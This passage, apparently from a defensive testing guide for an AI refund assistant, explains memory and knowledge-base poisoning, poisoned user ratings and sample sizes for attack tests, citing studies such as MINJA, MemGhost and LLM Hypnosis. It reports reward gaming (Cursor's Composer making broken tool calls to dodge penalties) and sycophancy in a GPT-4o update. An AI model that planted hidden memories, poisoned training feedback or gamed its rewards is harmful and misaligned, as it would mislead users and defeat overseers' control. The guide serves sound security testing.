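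Two parallel requests can both pass a check if the service checks the second before it records the first. Suppose two refund requests for the espresso machine arrive 50 milliseconds apart. The service checks the order for the first request and finds no earlier refund. Before it records the payment, it checks the order for the second request and again finds none, so the shop pays $520 instead of $260. The usual fix is to have the database check the order and mark it as refunded in one indivisible operation, so that the check for the second request finds the mark. A double refund can also happen without an attacker, because an agent that gets no reply from a tool may call it again. Since the result depends on timing, the tester should send the pair many times, with a fresh order each time.

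A related test is to delay a safety check's answer by ten seconds in the test environment and see whether the refund goes out in the meantime. If it does, the check only raises an alarm and doesn't block the action, as with the disguised code in Manus.

To test forged evidence, the tester needs to send the same request with no evidence, with a forgery and with a genuine record. If the assistant pays in all three cases, the forgery made no difference and the gate never worked. If it pays only for the forgery and the genuine record, the forgery got past the gate. The tester should place the forgery in the chat, in an order's gift message and in any document the assistant reads, because an agent that rejects a claim typed by a customer may accept the same words in an order record.

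Even when the record of the eligibility check is genuine, the customer may have lied to pass it. The shop can reduce this risk by having the service check the purchase date, product type and earlier refunds in its own records, so that the model judges only the description of the fault. A customer could still lie about a leak, but lying would not get her a refund on a machine she bought two years ago.

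## Can planted text in memory or a knowledge base steer later answers?

Yes, in experiments from 2025 and 2026, planted text often changed what an agent did in later sessions. When users shared a memory, it also affected other people. Companies have also tried the technique on live assistants. Success rates vary widely, partly because harmless text in the same store can crowd out the attacker's text.

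### How stored text gets back into the context

Three kinds of feedback loop change what a system has stored but leave the model itself alone.

| Loop | Who writes the text | When a model reads it again | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The agent, from a conversation or from content it reads | At the start of each session, or when a request resembles the memory | The same user, or everyone if users share a memory |
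| Fetched documents | Staff, or software that copies in tickets, emails or web pages | When a question resembles the document | Everyone whose questions search that store |
| Summaries and procedures | The agent, after a conversation or task | In the next session, or when a similar task comes up | The same user, or everyone if agents share procedures |

Stored text can steer later answers only if software puts it back into a model's context. Some agents load their notes at the start of every session. Others search for text that resembles the current request, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

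Suppose the refund assistant fetches the three closest tickets for each question. For a question about returning a kettle, the three closest genuine tickets have similarity scores of 0.90, 0.87 and 0.83. A planted ticket that scores 0.85 takes third place and enters the context. If the third genuine ticket had scored 0.86, the planted one would not have entered the context.

Legitimate text can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely, or with more authority, than its origin justified, as Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, an October survey that draws on 683 papers. For example, "I thought I had 40 days" is an ordinary remark in a customer's ticket, but it can look like the returns policy once it's in the shop's knowledge base.

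### Poisoning a memory that users share

The MINJA attack needs only an ordinary user's access. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, assumed that all users share one store of past questions and the agent's reasoning about them. The agent fetches the records most similar to a new question and uses them as examples. The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, such as two patients, when another user asks about one of them.

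The attacker first asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent looks up B and saves the question with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the question several times, removing a little more of the claim each time. The agent fetches its earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it keeps looking up B even after the claim is gone. Its memory now contains ordinary-looking questions about A, saved with reasoning that leads to B. When a clinician asks about A, the agent is likely to fetch these records.

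Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents that handled health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the planted reasoning, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim produced the error the attacker intended. Performance on unrelated health and shopping questions fell by less than 2%, so an owner who monitored only general accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

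The researchers also varied the number of harmless questions from other users. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on later questions.

| What the agent confuses | 25 harmless questions | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 69% | 61% | 44% | 31% |
| Medicines | 96% | 88% | 82% | 89% |
| Products in a web shop | 99% | 98% | 97% | 98% |

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six harmless records, the rates fell to 7% and zero. But two of those records were correct answers about the victim patient, while the harmless questions in Dong and colleagues' tests didn't involve the victim. The attacker also planted only two questions, compared with 15 in the earlier health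 and shopping tests.

Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital's store, which could hold millions of records, would be much harder to poison. The extra records seem to help only if they are close enough to the victim's question to be retrieved instead of the planted ones. When their agent fetched ten records instead of three, the attack's success rate rose to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. They tested only one pair of patients, so the exact figures are weak evidence. For the shop, the results suggest that answers about a new product with few tickets would be easier to poison than answers about a popular one.

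Both experiments used old models and depended on users sharing a memory. If each user had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account, which Dong and colleagues consider feasible.

### Planting a memory with one email

An attacker can also send text to somebody else's agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that researchers published four kinds of attack on agents within about ten days in July 2026, including poisoned memory.

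*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MemGhost, a model that writes emails to plant false memories in personal agents. The researchers trained it against a simulated agent, rewarding emails that got the agent to save a false memory without mentioning it in its reply. MemGhost then had one attempt at each test case, with no feedback. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the agent saved the memory, didn't tell the user it had done so and acted on the memory in a later session.

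When agents checked email in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases against the open-source personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. Against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4%. Five handwritten attacks based on a blunt request to save something silently never succeeded against either agent.

The next table separates the three conditions for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4.

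| Situation | Saved the false memory | Reply didn't reveal the attack | Memory changed later behaviour | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks email in the background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| User asks the agent to check email | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| User also asks what the agent did | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |

Asking the agent to account for its actions exposed nearly every attack, but the agent still saved the false memory in about two-thirds of cases. The user would then have to notice and delete it. Reporting only the final column would make this question look like a much better defence than it is.

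The planted text can be a plain statement of fact. In an example from Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, an email says that a colleague's address has changed. The agent remembers this and later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The attacker can't see the user's future requests, but can choose wording that is close to many likely ones:

score(p) = (1/n) × [cos(E(p), E(q₁)) + … + cos(E(p), E(qₙ))]

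Here p is the planted text, q₁ to qₙ are sample texts, E turns a text into its embedding, and cos measures how similar two embeddings are. The agent is more likely to fetch the text if its score is higher. Torres and colleagues tested five agents and four models. They got their text into memory about 98% of the time, but it took effect later only about 60% of the time, so finding planted text in a store doesn't prove that it will steer an answer.

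*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that poisoned memories moved answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases with no defence. Text that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than text typed by users. This is another reason to plant test text in order records as well as in the chat.

The effect may also take time to appear. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher who worked on a study of 2,614 simulated attacks explains that some looked normal at each step and became apparent only in later interactions. Some of these waited for a trigger, and others gradually changed the agent's behaviour. Because the attacks were simulated, the study doesn't estimate how common they are in practice.

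### Cases in live assistants

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. A "Summarize with AI" button on a company's web page opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled message, which contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including a security vendor, in links from 60 days of email traffic.

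This is good evidence of attempts, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, has added protections against these attacks and says several previously reported behaviours no longer occur. The method may get around some defences against hostile documents, because the message arrives in the input box as if the user had written it.

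Researchers have shown stronger effects in particular products. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that Johann Rehberger used web content in 2024 to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. These instructions made ChatGPT keep leaking a user's data in later chats. OpenAI blocked the route used to leak the data, but untrusted content could still write to memory.

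The same article describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used fetched content. Hidden text in an email caused Copilot to reveal internal company data when the user later asked an ordinary question. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it, and nobody reported real-world abuse.

The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026) describes a test by Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, on an agent it had set up on Amazon Bedrock. Planted text altered the agent's session summaries, which carried the malicious instructions into later sessions.

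OpenClaw doesn't plan to treat attacks like MemGhost as ordinary bugs. Its policy excludes prompt injection unless the attack also crosses a boundary such as an approval or a tool restriction, and MemGhost writes memories with a tool the agent is allowed to use. OpenClaw told The Hacker News that operators should have a separate agent read untrusted email, without access to memory, files or the command line, and pass on only a summary. That objection is fair, because MemGhost wasn't tested against this arrangement, but a summary could include a false address or returns period.

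The original tests also began with the email already in the inbox. Yechao Zhang, the paper's first author, later told The Hacker News that the team had sent its emails through ordinary Gmail accounts. Some went to spam, but the text still ended up in memory in more than half of the cases.

### Following a marker through the refund assistant

Support tickets are an obvious place to start testing. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security company Forcepoint names them among the possible routes into an agent's memory.

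A marker is a harmless piece of text that appears nowhere else, such as the part number LARK-4471 for an invented kettle. It shows where a customer's text travels. The tester works on a copy of the assistant, with two test accounts:

1. Before planting anything, ask for the kettle's part number from both accounts. The assistant shouldn't know it.
2. From the first account, open a ticket that mentions the part number. Close the ticket and run the copying job.
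3. Start a new session from the same account and ask for the part number. Do some unrelated tasks, then ask again in later sessions.
4. Ask the same question from the second account, which has no history.
5. Delete the ticket through the shop's normal procedure and ask again from both accounts. Then run the background jobs once more and repeat the questions.

The questions must not contain the marker, because the assistant could repeat it from them. At each step, the tester also searches the memory store, the knowledge base and the execution logs for the marker.

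| Result | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The marker is in a store but not in any model's context | The system saved the text | That no other question would fetch it |
| The marker is in the context but not in the reply | The system selected the text and gave it to the model | That the text had no influence on the reply |
| The first account gets the marker in a new session | The text survives between sessions | That it came from memory and not the knowledge base |
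| The second account gets the marker | One customer's text can reach another customer | That it can change a decision |
| The second account doesn't get it | These questions didn't bring out the marker | That the customers' data is separate |
| Either account gets it after deletion | Deletion left a copy somewhere | That this is the only copy |
| Neither account gets it after deletion | These questions found no surviving copy | That no copy or paraphrase remains |

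The logs usually show which store supplied the marker. The tester can confirm this by repeating the test with the copying job switched off and the marker mentioned only in a conversation. If the second account still gets the marker, the memory store is probably at fault. That would be a privacy failure, because the shop never intended one customer's memories to reach another. If the marker appears only when the copying job is on, the assistant is sharing tickets as designed, but nobody checked the text first.

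Testers should be most cautious when a test comes back clean after the planted text is deleted. The agent may have written a summary that keeps the planted claim but drops the exact part number, so testers should look for the claim's meaning as well as the number. Chen and colleagues observe that one successful path is enough to prove an attack, but proving recovery requires checking every relevant place where the text could become active again. They found little evidence on repairing entries derived from a poisoned one, or on what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair.

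The earlier example of a false 40-day returns period can test whether planted text changes a decision. Suppose the real period is 30 days and the second account requests a refund for a kettle bought 35 days ago. If the assistant says the kettle qualifies, but a copy without the ticket says it doesn't, the ticket changed the answer. If the payment ledger also shows a refund, the false statement got past the gate.

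### Which defences help

The shop should record who wrote each entry and which earlier texts it came from. Zhang and colleagues recommend such records, and also recommend logging memory changes and having the user confirm before an agent saves anything sensitive. OpenClaw says it is considering similar controls. The record helps only if code acts on it, for instance by letting the agent answer policy questions only from documents written by staff. A summary should carry the label of its least trusted source. Otherwise, a customer's claim will be stored as the agent's own note. Even an accurate record might name the user as the author of text planted through the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

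Separating customers' data prevents one customer's memories from reaching another, provided that code uses the signed-in identity to pick the customer's store before any search begins. This would have stopped MINJA unless the attacker also took over an account. It wouldn't stop text planted in an email to the victim's own agent. It also doesn't protect the shop's knowledge base, which is useful because all customers share it.

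Staff can review text before the shop shares it through the knowledge base. It is probably safest for a staff member to check the facts and write a short answer, which the shop publishes instead of the customer's ticket. This takes time, and a reviewer who doesn't compare each claim with the policy may approve a false one that sounds plausible.

Automatic review has had mixed results. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for MINJA's questions. A prompt written for the health agents flagged 131 of 135 attacks in the patient test but none of the 135 in the shopping test. A more general prompt caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in the patient test. Sunil and colleagues tested a system that gave each new memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it saved 82 entries,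 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one a perfect score.

Defenses in later tests also left gaps. A filter designed to detect prompt injection missed about 92% of MemGhost's emails. In *MemPoison*, cleaning the memory cut the attack success rate to 27%. Torres and colleagues check text before saving it and again after fetching it, and they report far fewer successful attacks while the agents remained useful. An owner can also have the agent save less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and fetching memories more freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

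Setting entries to expire limits how long a planted one can do damage, but an attacker can plant it just before the victim asks a question. Deleting old entries may also remove correct ones that would have been retrieved instead of the attacker's. It makes sense to let customers' statements expire quickly and keep policies that staff have checked. An entry's age should be counted from the date of the original text, since an agent that rewrites an old memory could otherwise renew it indefinitely.

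To delete the planted text completely, the shop has to find every search entry, memory and summary that came from the ticket. If it hasn't recorded where each one came from, rebuilding the knowledge base and its search index from checked documents may be more reliable than searching for copies, though the shop would still have to clean its agents' memories separately. Until the cleanup is finished, a poisoned entry might still mislead a customer about the policy, but if the refund service checks the purchase date and returns period in the shop's own records, the entry couldn't make a 35-day-old kettle eligible for a refund.

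## Can user ratings be used to change the model?

In experiments on small open models, ratings of the kind any user can give changed the model, making it more likely to choose a false claim or write insecure code. The effect on facts was strong when the model had to pick between two answers, but it mostly disappeared when the model answered freely. Unlike text planted in a memory or knowledge base, ratings can alter the model itself, so deleting the conversation afterwards doesn't reverse the change.

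### How a rating becomes training data

In the refund assistant, the customer rates the conversation at step 9 and the shop keeps the rating for later training. A typical loop then works like this:

1. The product stores the rating with the customer's messages and the assistant's reply.
2. Software gathers the ratings from a given period, perhaps filters them, and mixes them with other training data.
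3. A training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that approved answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely.
4. The company tests the new version and releases it to everyone.

Developers can carry out the third step in several ways. Some train a separate model to predict ratings and use its predictions to score new answers. Others train directly on the ratings. One direct method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer, and it tries to reduce this quantity:

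loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The value r is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training, and z measures how far the model's answers have moved overall. β is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a prompt makes the shop's assistant say "30 days" half the time and "90 days" the other half, and a customer approves "90 days". Before training, r and z are both zero, so the loss is 0.500. If training raises the probability of "90 days" to 80%, r becomes 0.47 and z becomes 0.19. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.493. After a thumbs-down, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.507, so training would have lowered the probability of "90 days" instead. The loss does not depend on whether the returns period really is 90 days.

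### An attacker with only prompts and ratings

The best-known early case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay, launched in March 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day after users got it to post offensive messages. Research on poisoned ratings came later and usually gave the attacker more access than a customer has. In RankPoison (2023), a malicious annotator reversed preference labels so that harmful answers ranked higher. PoisonBench (2024) tested a range of models, and even small amounts of poisoned preference data affected them, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025).

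Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025, later revised). This attacker can write prompts and rate the replies, but the model writes every reply.

Such an attacker can't approve an answer the model never gives, so the researchers ask the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. The attacker approves the false statement when it appears and disapproves of the true one. The choice needs to be fairly even, because if the model already gave the false answer to the prompt every time, training on the approvals would change little. In a second version, the attacker also adds the question whose answer they want to corrupt, so that training links the false answer to that question.

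In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated examples. They poisoned 200 of these and took the other 1,800 from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. They then questioned the model using prompts that left out the attacker's instruction to choose at random.

| What the attacker wanted | Result when the model chose between two answers | Result when it answered freely |
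|---|---|---|
| A claim that an invented animal exists | 51%, or 65% with the question added (5% before training) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before training) | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |
| The invented animal, using another training method (DPO) | 11% | 5% |
| False claims from an attacker who also writes the answers | 97% | 93% |

The insecure code is the strongest evidence that the attack could matter in practice, because 60% of the solutions the model wrote freely switched off the check that a server is genuine. Without that check, an attacker on the network can intercept data. But the paper's training and test examples ask for code that contacts the same website, so the result may not extend to programming in general. In the two-answer test, the model chose the insecure code 53% of the time, which doesn't show a strong preference because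 choosing at random would give 50%.

False claims were much harder to get into free answers. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, 10% to 40% of them poisoned, the model still went back to its original answers. In preliminary runs with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the attacker's content appeared in 16% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it contradict what it has learned.

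DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, largely resisted the attack. Its 11% is far below 51% or 65% and not much above the 5% starting rate, although the paper calls its effects "comparable" to those of KTO. These results don't show that the attack works equally well with every training method, but only one setting of DPO was tested, so an owner who uses it can't assume it is safe.

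The feedback was also simulated by a script that assembled the training examples and assigned the ratings. The researchers didn't attack a live service, which might have filtered out the examples. They did test whether a stronger model, GPT-5, would give the false answer, which is the first step of the attack. It did so in 43% of 150 samples when the prompt asked for a random choice. An attacker could therefore have found false answers to approve, but the test doesn't show that approving them would have changed GPT-5.

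In the last row of the table, an attacker who could write the answers as well as rate them got false claims into 93% of free answers. An ordinary user may also be able to write the answers if a product accepts the answer's text along with the rating and doesn't check that the model wrote it.

### The number of poisoned ratings and their share

Having many honest users may not protect a company from an attacker's ratings. In a test with the false financial news, Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, so about 1% of the training set was poisoned. The model chose the false news 73% of the time after training, compared with 34% before.

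They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them. They didn't test this explanation directly. The 73% comes from the two-answer test.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in the documents models learn from at the start of training. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish to each training set. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally.

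At every model size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. When they increased the clean examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

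These experiments support the idea that large amounts of unrelated data don't offer much protection, but they don't show that 250 ratings would be enough to change a product. Souly and colleagues' attacker wrote the training text. Ordinary documents were unlikely to teach the model a different response to the trigger phrase, whereas a false returns period has to compete with whatever the model has already learned about returns. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish attack would survive the further training that companies do before release.

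Honest ratings about the same subject may still help, as a simplified example from the code editor Cursor shows. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit, and users accept or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward is

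0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time. Suppose honest users accept a piece of insecure code 20% of the time. Its average reward is −0.05, so the model learns not to suggest it. If an attacker's accounts supply one in ten of the responses to that suggestion and always accept it, the acceptance rate rises to 28% and the average reward to +0.03, so the model learns to suggest the insecure code.

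In this example, the attacker needs to control a tenth of the responses to one suggestion, which could be a tiny share of all the responses the product collects. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and nobody has demonstrated this attack on it. For the shop, the calculation suggests that a rarely discussed product would be an easier target than a popular one, as it would be for someone planting text in the knowledge base.

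### A loop that failed without an attacker

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

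OpenAI trains its models with several such signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. According to its early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had changed other things at the same time, including memory, and its account doesn't separate their effects. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

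The checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the positive test results and user feedback. The user trial was a poor check on the training, since both relied partly on whether people liked the answers.

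By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, add tests for sycophancy, and give more weight to what expert testers noticed.

The refund assistant could fail in the same way. Customers who get refunds will probably rate the conversation more highly than those who don't. If the shop trains its refund agent on those ratings, the agent may become more likely to decide that a fault qualifies, even if every customer is honest. The shop should therefore judge approval decisions by whether they followed the policy, and not use ratings to train them.

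### Products that learn from their users

Cursor retrains its models unusually often. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect data for the next training step. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor was doing something similar with its coding model, Composer. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours.

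Cursor tests each new version of Composer for serious regressions before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which the rewards taught the model bad behavior. In one, the training system discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. In the other, it learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Cursor noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither case involved an attacker, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention any per-account limit or filter for malicious responses.

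GitHub has also begun training Copilot on more of its users' activity. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced in March that from 24 April the company would train on interactions from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. According to a separate GitHub post, the data can include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the code users accept and their changes to it. GitHub excludes the Business and Enterprise plans. In that post, GitHub doesn't say how often it retrains its models or how it would detect malicious feedback.

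ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user rates it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so at that time a rating would usually have taken far longer to affect the model than at Cursor.

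Anthropic doesn't train on its business customers' conversations by default, but it may train on those a user rates, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch the rating buttons off. On consumer plans, users choose whether to allow training on their chats, and Anthropic may also use any chats they rate. In both cases, it separates ratings from user IDs before using them. This protects privacy but could make it harder to find all the ratings from a malicious account, unless Anthropic has some other way to group them.

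These companies may have unpublished defences, so the lack of detail isn't evidence that an attack would work. A customer who opts out keeps their own data out of training but may still receive a model that other people's ratings have changed.

### Testing without retraining the live model

A tester first needs to find out whether the shop uses its ratings for training. Many companies use ratings only for reports, in which case this attack has no route to the model. If the shop trains on them, the tester can examine most of the route on a copy of the system and stop before any training begins.

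Testers can start by rating a conversation that contains a harmless marker, then tracing the marker to the file that the training program would read. The file should record which account gave the rating, which version of the model wrote the answer and the filter's result. If the marker never reaches the file, testers should be able to find in the logs which step removed it.

Next, the tester tries to submit ratings that should be impossible:

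| What the tester submits | Result that should be impossible |
|---|---|
| A rating with an edited copy of the assistant's answer | Training data containing words the model didn't write |
| A rating for another customer's conversation | A training example credited to the wrong person |
| The same rating 100 times | More than one training example |
| Many ratings from one account | More examples than the shop's limit allows |

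The edited answer is the most urgent of these because it would give the attacker the stronger position that Hillel and colleagues tested. The shop can prevent it by having the browser send only a conversation number and the rating, and having the server take the answer from its own records.

To learn whether poisoned ratings would change an answer, the tester can train three copies of a model. The first gets only ordinary ratings. The second gets the same ratings plus 200 honest ones about the returns period, and the third gets the ordinary ratings plus 200 that approve a false period. If only the third copy gives the false period, the content of the ratings caused the change, rather than the added number of ratings about returns. The tester should ask questions in the words customers use and let the model answer freely, because the two-answer test can make the attack look much stronger than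 it is.

This needn't be expensive with a small model. Each of Hillel and colleagues' training runs took less than an hour on one H100 AI processor. For products that learn from accepted and rejected suggestions, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop that a tester could adapt. But a small model may respond differently from the one the shop uses, so fine-tuning a copy of the shop's own model with its usual method will be more informative, if the shop can do that.

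Testers also need to be careful with rating buttons on products they don't control. Under OpenAI's rule, for example, rating a response can send an attack conversation to the provider for training, even if the account has opted out.

### Protecting the next version

Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute is easy to do and makes an attack more laborious. If an attacker needs 200 ratings and the shop uses at most five per account in each training round, the attacker needs 40 accounts. Requiring a completed order for every rating would also make the attack more expensive. The limit should be a fixed number, because a percentage would allow more ratings per account as the dataset grows. In a set of 100,000 ratings, a 1% limit would let one account contribute 1,000.

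Attackers can get around these limits by using more accounts or spreading their ratings over several rounds. The shop can look for this by counting ratings by subject as well as by account. If 60 new accounts approve answers about the same kettle in one week, somebody should read those conversations before training starts. Whoever applies the limits must do so before removing the account details.

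Filtering is harder. A filter could reject conversations in which the user tells the model what to say or asks it to choose between prepared answers. That would catch the simplest form of Hillel and colleagues' attack, but they also tested different wordings and found that a mixture worked at least as well as a single one. A filter that recognises only known wordings would therefore miss some attacks, and it would also remove some honest conversations, such as customers playing word games with the assistant.

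Checking the approved answer is probably more reliable. The shop can compare any statement about prices or returns with its written policy, and a software company can scan approved code for known flaws. A false claim that the policy doesn't cover could still get through. Discarding rejected examples can also cause problems. When Cursor discarded broken tool calls, its model learned to make more of them. Hillel and colleagues didn't test any of these defences, so there is little evidence of how well they would work against a determined attacker.

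It may be safest to use ratings only to choose which conversations staff read. A staff member could review an answer that received a thumbs-down and write a better one for training. An attacker could then waste staff time but could not directly choose what the model learned. This costs more than automatic training, and a careless reviewer could still approve a false answer.

Before each release, the shop should ask the old and new versions the same questions and compare the answers. General ability tests aren't enough, because scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after poisoning in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. The questions should cover what an attacker would want to change, such as return periods and refund decisions, and some should stay out of the training data. Even a good set of questions will probably miss a change that appears only after a secret trigger phrase,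 because the tester would have to guess the phrase.

If a bad version gets through, the shop must be able to restore an earlier one. It should keep each version with a list of the ratings used to train it, and practise switching back. Frequent retraining makes it harder to decide which version to restore. A company that releases a model every five hours could have produced more than 30 versions by the time it discovers a week-old attack.

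Further training on clean data is a less certain remedy. When Souly and colleagues tried it on a backdoor that made a model switch to German, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Restoring a version from before the attack is more dependable, but the shop must also remove the poisoned ratings from its stored data, or the next round of training could bring the problem back.

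## How many attempts show that a weakness is present or absent?

One confirmed success shows that a weakness is present, but no number of failures proves that it is absent. After 149 runs with no success, it is unlikely that the attack works as often as one time in fifty. The number of runs a tester needs depends on the lowest success rate the owner cares about.

### Why the same attack can fail and then succeed

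A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually picks one by a weighted random draw. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a small difference at the start of a reply can decide whether the refund agent refuses a request or calls the refund tool. An agent that works in several steps makes many such draws.

The knowledge base may also return different tickets between runs, or the model router may pick the other model. Developers can turn the randomness down so that replies repeat more often, but small numerical differences on the servers can still change a reply. Testers also learn little about the product this way unless customers get the same setting.

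A single improper refund, confirmed in the shop's ledger, proves that the assistant can issue one, but a single refusal is only weak evidence that it can't. An attack that works 20% of the time has an 80% chance of failing on the first try and about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row.

### How many runs to make

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p and no run affects another. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so n runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is

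c = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Solving for n gives the number of runs needed to see a success with confidence c:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If an attack works 2% of the time and the tester wants 95% confidence, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0202, or about 148.3, so the tester needs 149 runs.

| How often the attack works | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
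| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The same formula helps to interpret a test with no successes. If the true success rate were about 3%, 100 runs would produce no success only 5% of the time. The exact rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), which can be approximated by dividing three by the number of runs.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on a browser agent running Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent attempt, a true success rate of up to 2.3% is still plausible. The evidence is stronger if the testers attacked each scenario many times, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

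When an attack succeeds, the tester should still finish the planned number of runs. Stopping at the first success, say on the third run, would suggest a success rate of 33% when the true rate could be far lower. Even with nine successes in 50 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 31%.

### A chain that works once in a hundred

Many attacks need several things to go wrong in turn, as the forged payment to the travel agent Varda did. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a gift message in the shop's order system. The order agent copies the command into its report 10% of the time. When it does, the orchestrator brings in the refund agent 50% of the time, and when that happens, the refund agent calls the refund tool 20% of the time. The whole chain works in

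0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01

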